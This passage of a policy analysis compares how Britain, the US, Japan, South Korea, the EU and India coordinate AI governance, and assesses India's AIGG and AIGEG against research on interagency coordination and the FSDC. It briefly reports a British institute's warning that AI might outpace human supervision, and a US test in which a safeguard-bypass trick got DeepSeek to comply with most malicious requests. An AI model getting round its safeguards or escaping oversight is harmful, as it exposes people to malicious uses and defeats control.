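Britain's technical advice comes from its AI Security Institute, which Sunak's government founded in 2023. The institute tests advanced models, as it did with Mythos in April, and researches their risks.

The institute also has direct access to the prime minister. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to Andy Burnham, now prime minister, that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. It warned that AI might outpace people's ability to supervise and control it if nothing changed, but stressed how uncertain this was.

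Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The government released the whole letter, so Parliament could compare the prime minister's proposals with the advice behind them. India's TPEC has published nothing comparable.

The institute is much weaker in its dealings with companies. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work but pointed out that it "is not a regulator". Companies give it access voluntarily. They do not have to show it a model before release or tell it about an accident. A developer can go ahead with a model even if the institute considers it unsafe.

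These were three of ten gaps the committee found in Britain's arrangements. Others included the lack of any power to halt a release, weak protection for whistleblowers, and too few controls on what companies do with a model internally before releasing it. The model in the third Indian case, which finds software flaws, would expose most of the same gaps in Britain. The British government would probably know more about the model, since the institute has the staff and relationships to test it early, but it could not stop the launch either.

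Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Commons committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on the company, and asked whether the leading laboratories would accept the government's principles. Burnham replied that he had been talking to them and that some people in the industry were asking for intervention. That is encouraging, but a government with a right to the evidence would not have to rely on voluntary disclosure.

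Skilled staff are the institute's main asset, and they are expensive. The latest budget put another £500 million into testing advanced AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The announcement did not give the institute's share, but even a small fraction would far exceed the roughly two million dollars India has set aside over five years for its own institute and related research.

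### A Cabinet committee, but no bill

On 30 November Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. It is meant to take advantage of AI while managing it safely. Unlike the 2023 team and the DRCF, the new committee can settle a dispute between, say, the interior and business departments, because in Britain a Cabinet committee's decisions bind ministers in the same way as the full Cabinet's.

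The announcement did not name the other members or say how the committee would work with regulators. Independent regulators do not normally sit on such committees, and ministers cannot tell the competition authority how to decide a case. The new committee could improve coordination among departments but do little to coordinate the 13 or more regulators. In early December, the committee was less than a week old and had no record to judge.

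A British prime minister can order a review quickly but needs a statute to create a permanent duty to report cyberattacks. After a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. He suspected that the attackers had used AI tools. A bill before parliament would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours, but it did not clearly cover government services. The government offered an amendment that would only commit it to review whether to include them.

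The UK's promised AI law has made little progress. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the government's legislative plans, ministers said they would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that they had not produced a bill more than two years later. In a January speech reproduced on the parliamentary debate site Parallel Parliament (2026), a critic of the government complained that the policy had stalled and left companies unsure what to prepare for. In October, Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

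Parliament's human rights committee wanted a bill with stricter duties for riskier systems, prior approval for those that threaten human rights, and a new regulator that could take a system off the market. The bill would also ban some uses, including software that infers people's emotions. The committee argued that developers can too easily pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot a fault.

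The government's reply on 20 November emphasised the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later, Burnham indicated that countries should agree on international principles before Britain passes an AI law. He wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in November 2027. The compact would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. He accepted that some safeguards might have to come sooner, but the government has no timetable for a bill.

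A reasonable argument for this order is that, as the Commons committee noted, American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. But the EU has the same difficulty and made access to its market conditional on compliance. While it negotiates the rest, Britain could at least require companies that sell there to report incidents to the institute. Until parliament passes such a law, the institute will still need companies' permission to do its most important work.

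### Presidential orders in the United States

American presidents coordinate AI policy largely through executive orders, which are written instructions to federal agencies. Agencies must carry them out, but only with the powers and money that Congress has given them. A president can use an order to impose duties on a private company only where a statute allows it.

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 was an ambitious use of this method. He gave dozens of agencies tasks with deadlines, from writing testing guidance to appointing chief AI officers, and created a White House AI Council, led by his deputy chief of staff for policy, to track their progress. He also used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the commerce department. The department set up an AI safety institute within its National Institute of Standards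 and Technology.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. This removed the basis for both the reporting requirement for developers and the council. Three days later Trump signed his own order, which told his science adviser, his national security adviser and a new special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency to review what agencies had done under Biden and to write an action plan within 180 days. The science adviser, Michael Kratsios, heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Trump gave the new post to David Sacks, a technology investor.

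The arrangement, which Biden's staff had taken months to build, lost its legal foundation in a day without a vote in Congress, but much of it survived. The Office of Management and Budget, which controls how agencies buy and use technology, rewrote its instructions in April 2025 but kept the chief AI officers and extra checks on uses with a large effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies already had staff doing this work, and the new administration needed much the same people because it wanted agencies to use more AI.

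In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the testing institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the title. He told it to concentrate on standards and on demonstrable national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It remained the main point of contact for companies that want the government to test their models, and testing remained voluntary.

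One of the centre's evaluations is a good example of coordination that worked. In the action plan of July 2025, the White House asked the centre to evaluate leading Chinese models. The centre published results for DeepSeek's models about ten weeks later, on 30 September. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

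This case was easy, however, because the White House gave a clear task to one agency that already had the staff, and no other agency had to give up anything. DeepSeek had published its models' parameters, so the centre did not need the company's cooperation. The finding also suited an administration that wanted the world to buy American AI. An equally critical report on an American company would be a better test of the centre's independence. India's institute would face a similar test if it evaluated models that the IndiaAI Mission has paid for.

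### States that the White House cannot direct

State governments limit what the White House can coordinate because a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Only Congress, acting within its constitutional powers, can override a state law, though a court can strike one down.

Trump's allies first tried Congress, adding a ten-year freeze on state AI rules to a budget bill, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In September California adopted a law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Developers freed from Biden's federal reporting requirement in January therefore soon faced a different one from California, where several of them have their headquarters.

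In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the commerce department to identify those that conflicted with federal policy. He also wanted agencies to use some federal grants to pressure states. An order like this can make a state hesitate, but companies still have to obey the state's law unless a court blocks it or the legislature changes it.

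India's central government has a milder version of the problem. Parliament can legislate nationwide on online platforms and banking, but the states run most of the police, who would have to investigate deepfakes and other crimes involving AI. The AIGEG has no state members, and MeitY cannot direct state police through its order.

### What outlasts an order

The AIGEG is even easier to undo than Biden's arrangements were, because a new IT minister could replace MeitY's memorandum without going to the prime minister or parliament. This also has an advantage, since MeitY could correct the group's membership just as easily.

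The parts of the American system that survived had staff and a practical use that the next administration recognised. The DRCF has survived several changes of prime minister without a statute, partly because its members pay for it and would lose something if it closed. The AIGEG has neither protection, and the regulators, who might have the most reason to keep it going, are not members.

The group is most likely to have a lasting effect if it gets its decisions written into rules that other bodies control, such as the Reserve Bank's guidance. Those rules would remain even if a later minister abolished the group, whereas an unpublished agreement among ten officials would probably lapse when they left.

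## The designs compared, and when coordination works

The table covers the body or bodies closest to a national coordinator in each system. "Power to compel" means power over ministries, regulators or companies.

| | Chair | Legal basis | Seats for regulators | Expert advice | Power to compel | Secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGG, as proposed | PSA | Unspecified; no statute proposed | At least seven | TPEC and AISI | None | None proposed |
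| AIGEG, as created | IT minister | MeitY memorandum | None | TPEC | None of its own | No staff named; MeitY's secretary convenes it |
| Japan | Prime minister | Act of parliament | None; all cabinet ministers are members | Panel created by the headquarters | Can ask for information; no penalty for refusing | Cabinet Office |
| South Korea | President | Act of parliament | Ministers with regulatory powers, such as health and labour | Private-sector members | Council checks ministries' work; science ministry can fine companies after a grace period | Support team |
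| EU | AI Board: a member state's representative | AI Act | One seat per member state | Scientific panel; advisory forum | Board: none. Commission: can demand documents, restrict models and impose fines | AI Office |
| UK | DRCF: the members' chief executives in turn. Cabinet committee: prime minister | No statute for either | DRCF: all four members. Cabinet committee: not announced | AI Security Institute | DRCF: none. Cabinet committee: binds ministers | DRCF: small full-time team. Cabinet committee: not announced |
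| US | No standing council; White House advisers act for the president | Executive orders | None | CAISI | President can direct agencies, but not states | White House staff |

No coordinating body in the table can fine a company, so it is normal for the AIGEG to depend on others for enforcement.

The Group's lack of a named secretariat is less common. Japan's headquarters, South Korea's council, the EU's Board and the DRCF all have officials who prepare meetings and follow up on decisions.

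The AIGG would have included regulators under a weak chair, while the AIGEG has a stronger chair but no regulators. India has had both in finance since 2010, where a minister chairs a council that includes independent regulators.

### What helps agencies work together

For decades, American legal scholars mostly studied government agencies one at a time. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) examined what happens when several agencies each have legal authority over part of the same problem. Such shared authority is common. According to *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, the average American law gives powers to almost three agencies, and most joint policymaking is voluntary.

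Freeman and Rossi doubted that merging agencies would solve the problem. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed more than forty agencies, but disputes over who investigates drug trafficking continued. A single Indian AI regulator could have the same trouble, because its lending and privacy experts would still disagree about whether a bank may collect data on caste to test for bias.

Agencies coordinate most easily when each has something to gain. The US environmental and road safety agencies wrote a joint rule on cars' greenhouse gas emissions and fuel economy. They formed joint technical teams and shared data, but each kept its own model for estimating costs and benefits. Carmakers got one consistent set of standards.

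Permits for power lines on federal land were harder to coordinate. In 2005 Congress gave the energy department that job, and nine agencies signed an agreement the next year. The agreement had little effect, and companies still had to apply to one agency after another. In 2009 the agencies signed a new agreement that put the main landowning departments in charge of projects on their land, set deadlines and required a single file for each application.

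A clear lead here means an agency or official responsible for getting the whole job done. The energy department had the title of lead in 2006, so the title alone is evidently not enough. The 2009 agreement gave the lead to departments that already controlled the land.

Freeman and Rossi concluded that agencies that strongly disagree also need a way to settle disputes, with someone who has the final say. Their example was the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis and which can take up disputes between financial regulators. The example is weaker than it looks because the council's recommendations in such disputes do not bind the regulators.

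Freeman and Rossi also described how strongly a law can require one agency to consult another. Their American examples run from the weakest duty to the strongest:

1. The environmental agency "may consult" others before it registers a pesticide. This changes little, because it could have done so anyway.
2. Federal agencies must consult the wildlife agencies before a major action that could endanger a protected species.
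3. When the environmental agency writes pesticide rules, it must ask the agriculture and health secretaries for their views. If they reply within 30 days, it must publish their comments and its response.
4. The federal energy regulator can reject other agencies' recommendations on a hydropower licence only if they conflict with its legal duties, and it must publish its reasons.
5. The interior department needs the environmental agency's consent before it issues rules on coal-mining waste.

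The third duty probably has the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. An agency can still reject advice but must publicly explain why, which makes a good argument harder to ignore. Requiring the other agency's consent gives it more influence, but also lets it block the rule.

Consultation takes staff and money. Freeman and Rossi wanted agencies to budget for it and to start consulting before they settled on a position. A regulator that sees a draft a week before publication can correct mistakes but is unlikely to change the approach.

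Their evidence is a set of American cases, not a statistical test. Freeman had worked on several of the policies as a White House adviser in 2009 and 2010, which gave her inside knowledge and perhaps some sympathy for their main recommendation, more coordination by the president.

### Evidence from 58 countries

Research on financial stability committees comes closer to a test. Many countries created these committees after the 2008 crisis to bring together the central bank, the finance ministry and other regulators. *Financial stability committees and the countercyclical capital buffer* (Edge and Liang, 2020) found that most of them can only meet and discuss risks, and cannot order other agencies to act or even formally recommend it.

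Edge and Liang studied whether a committee's design affected what a country did. They looked at the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that a country can make its banks build up when risks are growing, because anyone can see whether a country has used it. The study covered 58 countries, according to Brookings' *Stronger financial stability governance leads to greater use of the countercyclical capital*.

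Countries with strong committees were more likely to raise the buffer. In the final version, *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2022), "strong" means that the committee has policy tools and a voting process. The likelihood was even higher where the committee or the finance ministry could set the buffer directly. An earlier version, *Financial Stability Committees and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (2020), also found an advantage for committees with fewer agencies, which have less trouble coordinating.

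These are correlations, and a government that worries about banking risks might both build a strong committee and raise the buffer, without one causing the other. Acting more often also doesn't mean acting well. And the buffer is a single number, whereas an AI group would have to deal with issues as different as deepfakes and jobs. Even so, the study is a reason to doubt that a group that only meets and talks will change much.

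*New Financial Stability Governance Structures and Central Banks* suggests one possible reason governments keep creating such groups. It concludes that about half the countries it studied had no structure that could avoid inertia by acting or directing others to act. Governments seemed to care more about political legitimacy, which they sought by giving the finance ministry a prominent role, and about keeping central banks from becoming too powerful.

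The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gives more practical advice. GAO (2023) lists eight practices for agencies that work together, and describes sites that sent a department inconsistent information because they had no common definition. India's incident database could have the same problem, since MeitY's committee defined an AI incident in two ways. An earlier GAO checklist includes whether a group tracks its progress, and suggests counting work for the group in each official's performance review, which would be an easy way to make busy civil servants take that work seriously.

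Some scholars think coordination is the wrong remedy. Biber (2012), in a reply to Freeman and Rossi, welcomed their article but saw the choice between combining decisions in one agency and dividing them among several as permanent. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* argues that Congress might have done better to separate American banking regulators' powers more clearly, because the coordination it required was weak.

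This objection applies to part of India's problem. If parliament decided whether a chatbot counts as an intermediary, MeitY would not need a group to discuss it. But clearer boundaries would not help with the biased lending model, where the Reserve Bank and the Data Protection Board both have a legitimate interest in the same data.

### India's council of financial regulators

India's Financial Stability and Development Council (FSDC) has the same weak legal basis as the AIGEG, but it has existed for more than fifteen years, long enough to judge what such a body can do. The government created it by notification on 30 December 2010, and it first met the next day, according to the Indian Economic Service's *Financial Stability and Development Council*. It replaced a committee, chaired by the Reserve Bank's governor, that had coordinated the regulators informally.

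*FSDC, 2010*, a note by the Indian policy institute IMPRI, traces the idea to a 2008 committee on financial reform led by the economist Raghuram Rajan. The global financial crisis then made it more urgent. The government told Parliament that it wanted to institutionalise and strengthen the existing arrangements.

A 2010 dispute had exposed how weak those arrangements were. Indian insurers sold a popular product that combined life insurance with an investment fund. In April the securities regulator barred 14 insurers from selling the product without its approval, but the insurance regulator told them to keep selling it. The informal committee did not settle the dispute. In June the government settled it in the insurance regulator's favour by emergency ordinance.

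Parliament replaced the ordinance with an act later that year. The act also created a separate joint committee to rule on similar disputes over products that fall between regulators. The finance minister chairs it, the Reserve Bank's governor is vice-chair, and its decisions bind the financial regulators. So for one narrow kind of dispute, India already has the sort of arbiter that Freeman and Rossi recommended, and creating it required a statute.

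The FSDC itself has no such power. The finance minister chairs it, and its members include the heads of the Reserve Bank and of the securities, insurance and pension regulators, along with the Chief Economic Adviser. The finance ministry provides its secretariat.

Much of the council's work goes through a subcommittee chaired by the Reserve Bank's governor. It meets more often than the full council, according to Drishti IAS, an Indian exam-preparation site. RBI's *20th Meeting of the FSDC Sub-Committee* (2017) dates the twentieth meeting to November 2017, which implies roughly three meetings a year. The chairs of the securities, pension and insolvency regulators attended in person, as did the senior civil servant for corporate affairs and three of the Reserve Bank's deputy governors. The finance minister does not sit on the subcommittee, so regulators can compare their plans without a politician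 chairing the meeting.

### What the council settled

Supervision of financial conglomerates is one of the council's clearer results. A large Indian group may own a bank, an insurer and a fund manager, each with its own regulator. The earlier committee began modest joint monitoring of such groups in 2004. The subcommittee set up a dedicated forum for this in 2012, and the four main regulators signed a cooperation agreement in 2013. The forum did not prevent the 2018 collapse of IL&FS, an infrastructure finance group with hundreds of subsidiaries, so regular meetings do not guarantee that regulators will spot trouble in time.

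The council's other notable success is directly relevant to the white paper. A saver's bank deposits, shares, insurance policies and pension come under four regulators, none of which could alone create a system for sharing all those records. Through the FSDC, the four agreed on a new kind of company, the account aggregator, which passes on a customer's financial data only with her consent. The Reserve Bank issued the rules in 2016. MeitY's committee later used this consent system as its main example of the techno-legal approach.

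The case fits Freeman and Rossi's account closely. All four regulators gained something, none gave up any powers, and the Reserve Bank took the lead because it could license the new companies. The FSDC has achieved much less in disputes where one regulator has to lose.

The rest of its record is hard to judge from outside. In a lower house exchange recorded in Lok Sabha's *FSDC* (2013), two members of parliament asked the government which suggestions it had accepted or rejected, and why. They would not have needed to ask if the council had been required to publish its recommendations and the replies.

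### Independence and the plan for a statute

The main criticism of the FSDC was that it could weaken the regulators' independence. In 2010 Duvvuri Subbarao, then governor of the Reserve Bank, objected to formal committees that placed the finance minister above the regulators. A finance minister may want low interest rates and easy lending before an election, and part of a central bank's job is to resist. Regular meetings chaired by the minister give him another opportunity to apply pressure.

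The subcommittee was a sensible compromise. The governor still chaired most of the detailed work, and the minister got a council that could consider the financial system as a whole. The minister could still pressure the governor, but that risk existed without the council, since a finance minister could always telephone the governor.

In March 2011 the government appointed a commission under B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, to review India's financial laws. Its 2013 report proposed turning the FSDC into a statutory body with formal responsibility for monitoring risks to the whole financial system and collecting data on them. P. J. Nayak, a commission member, dissented, partly because he thought the plan moved too much power to the finance ministry. Parliament never passed the commission's draft code, and the council still operates under a government order.

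A statute would have made the FSDC harder to abolish and given it firmer access to information. But Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, argues that when American legislators write coordination into law, they can blur who in the executive is accountable and make agencies more independent of the president. Nayak feared roughly the opposite in India, that agencies would become less independent of the executive. The effect depends largely on whom the statute puts in charge.

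The council has lasted through changes of government and several finance ministers, which suggests that an Indian coordinating body does not need a statute to last. But the council had the finance ministry's staff from the start, and its members already supervised the same companies and had reasons to meet.

### How the AIGG and the AIGEG measure up

The table applies the conditions from this research to the two Indian designs. A body has tools if it can take some action directly, as a finance ministry does when it sets the capital buffer.

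| Condition | AIGG, as proposed | AIGEG, as created |
|---|---|---|
| Clear lead | Partly met: the PSA chairs, but MeitY is responsible for regulation | Met |
| Way to settle disputes | Not met | Not met: no procedure, though the chair can go to the cabinet |
| Staff and money | Not met | Unknown: no budget, but MeitY may lend officials |
| Duties to consult and reply | Not met | Not met |
| The right members, and few of them | Partly met: regulators included, but too many seats and no finance ministry | Partly met: ten seats, but no regulators |
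| Tools and a voting process | Not met | Not met, though the chair's own ministry has some tools |
| Tracking of progress | Not met: no dates or responsible bodies in the action plan | Unknown: nothing published |

The AIGEG does somewhat better, mainly because of its chair. If Edge and Liang's finding carries over to AI, the group is most likely to act on online platforms, where the IT minister can have his own ministry amend the rules. It is least likely to act on lending, medicine or competition, where the powers belong to regulators outside the group.

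The AIGG's advantage was that those regulators would have been members. But without staff, an arbiter or a duty to consult, they would mostly have exchanged information. Exchanging information has some value, and the account aggregator shows that it can lead to closer cooperation when everyone benefits, but it does not settle disputes.

MeitY could fix some of the AIGEG's failures itself. Its action plan in the Guidelines sorts tasks into short, medium and long term, and the ministry could add a date and a responsible body to each in a few days. It could also publish regulators' comments on its draft platform rules, with its replies. It cannot require the Reserve Bank to do the same by memorandum, but it would be in a better position to ask if it had already done so itself.

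Settling disputes is harder. The group could agree to send the cabinet any disagreement it fails to resolve within, say, sixty days. This would work for ministries, but the cabinet should not decide how a regulator applies its own statute in a particular case. A binding arbiter for regulators would therefore need an act of parliament, as it did in 2010, and the planned AI law would be the obvious place for it.

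The FSDC's subcommittee is the best model for bringing the regulators back. The AIGEG could set up a similar committee of regulators that its minister does not sit on. The financial regulators do not need to wait for this. The Reserve Bank and the securities, insurance and pension regulators already meet in the FSDC's subcommittee, and they could invite the Data Protection Board to help write a common rule on testing lending and insurance models for bias.

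Outside finance, finding a chair would be difficult. The other financial regulators accept the seniority of the Reserve Bank's governor, but no Indian regulator has that standing on AI. The Data Protection Board is new, and the telecom and competition authorities each cover only part of the field. Rotating the chair every year, as Britain's four digital regulators do, would avoid the need to choose a single regulator.
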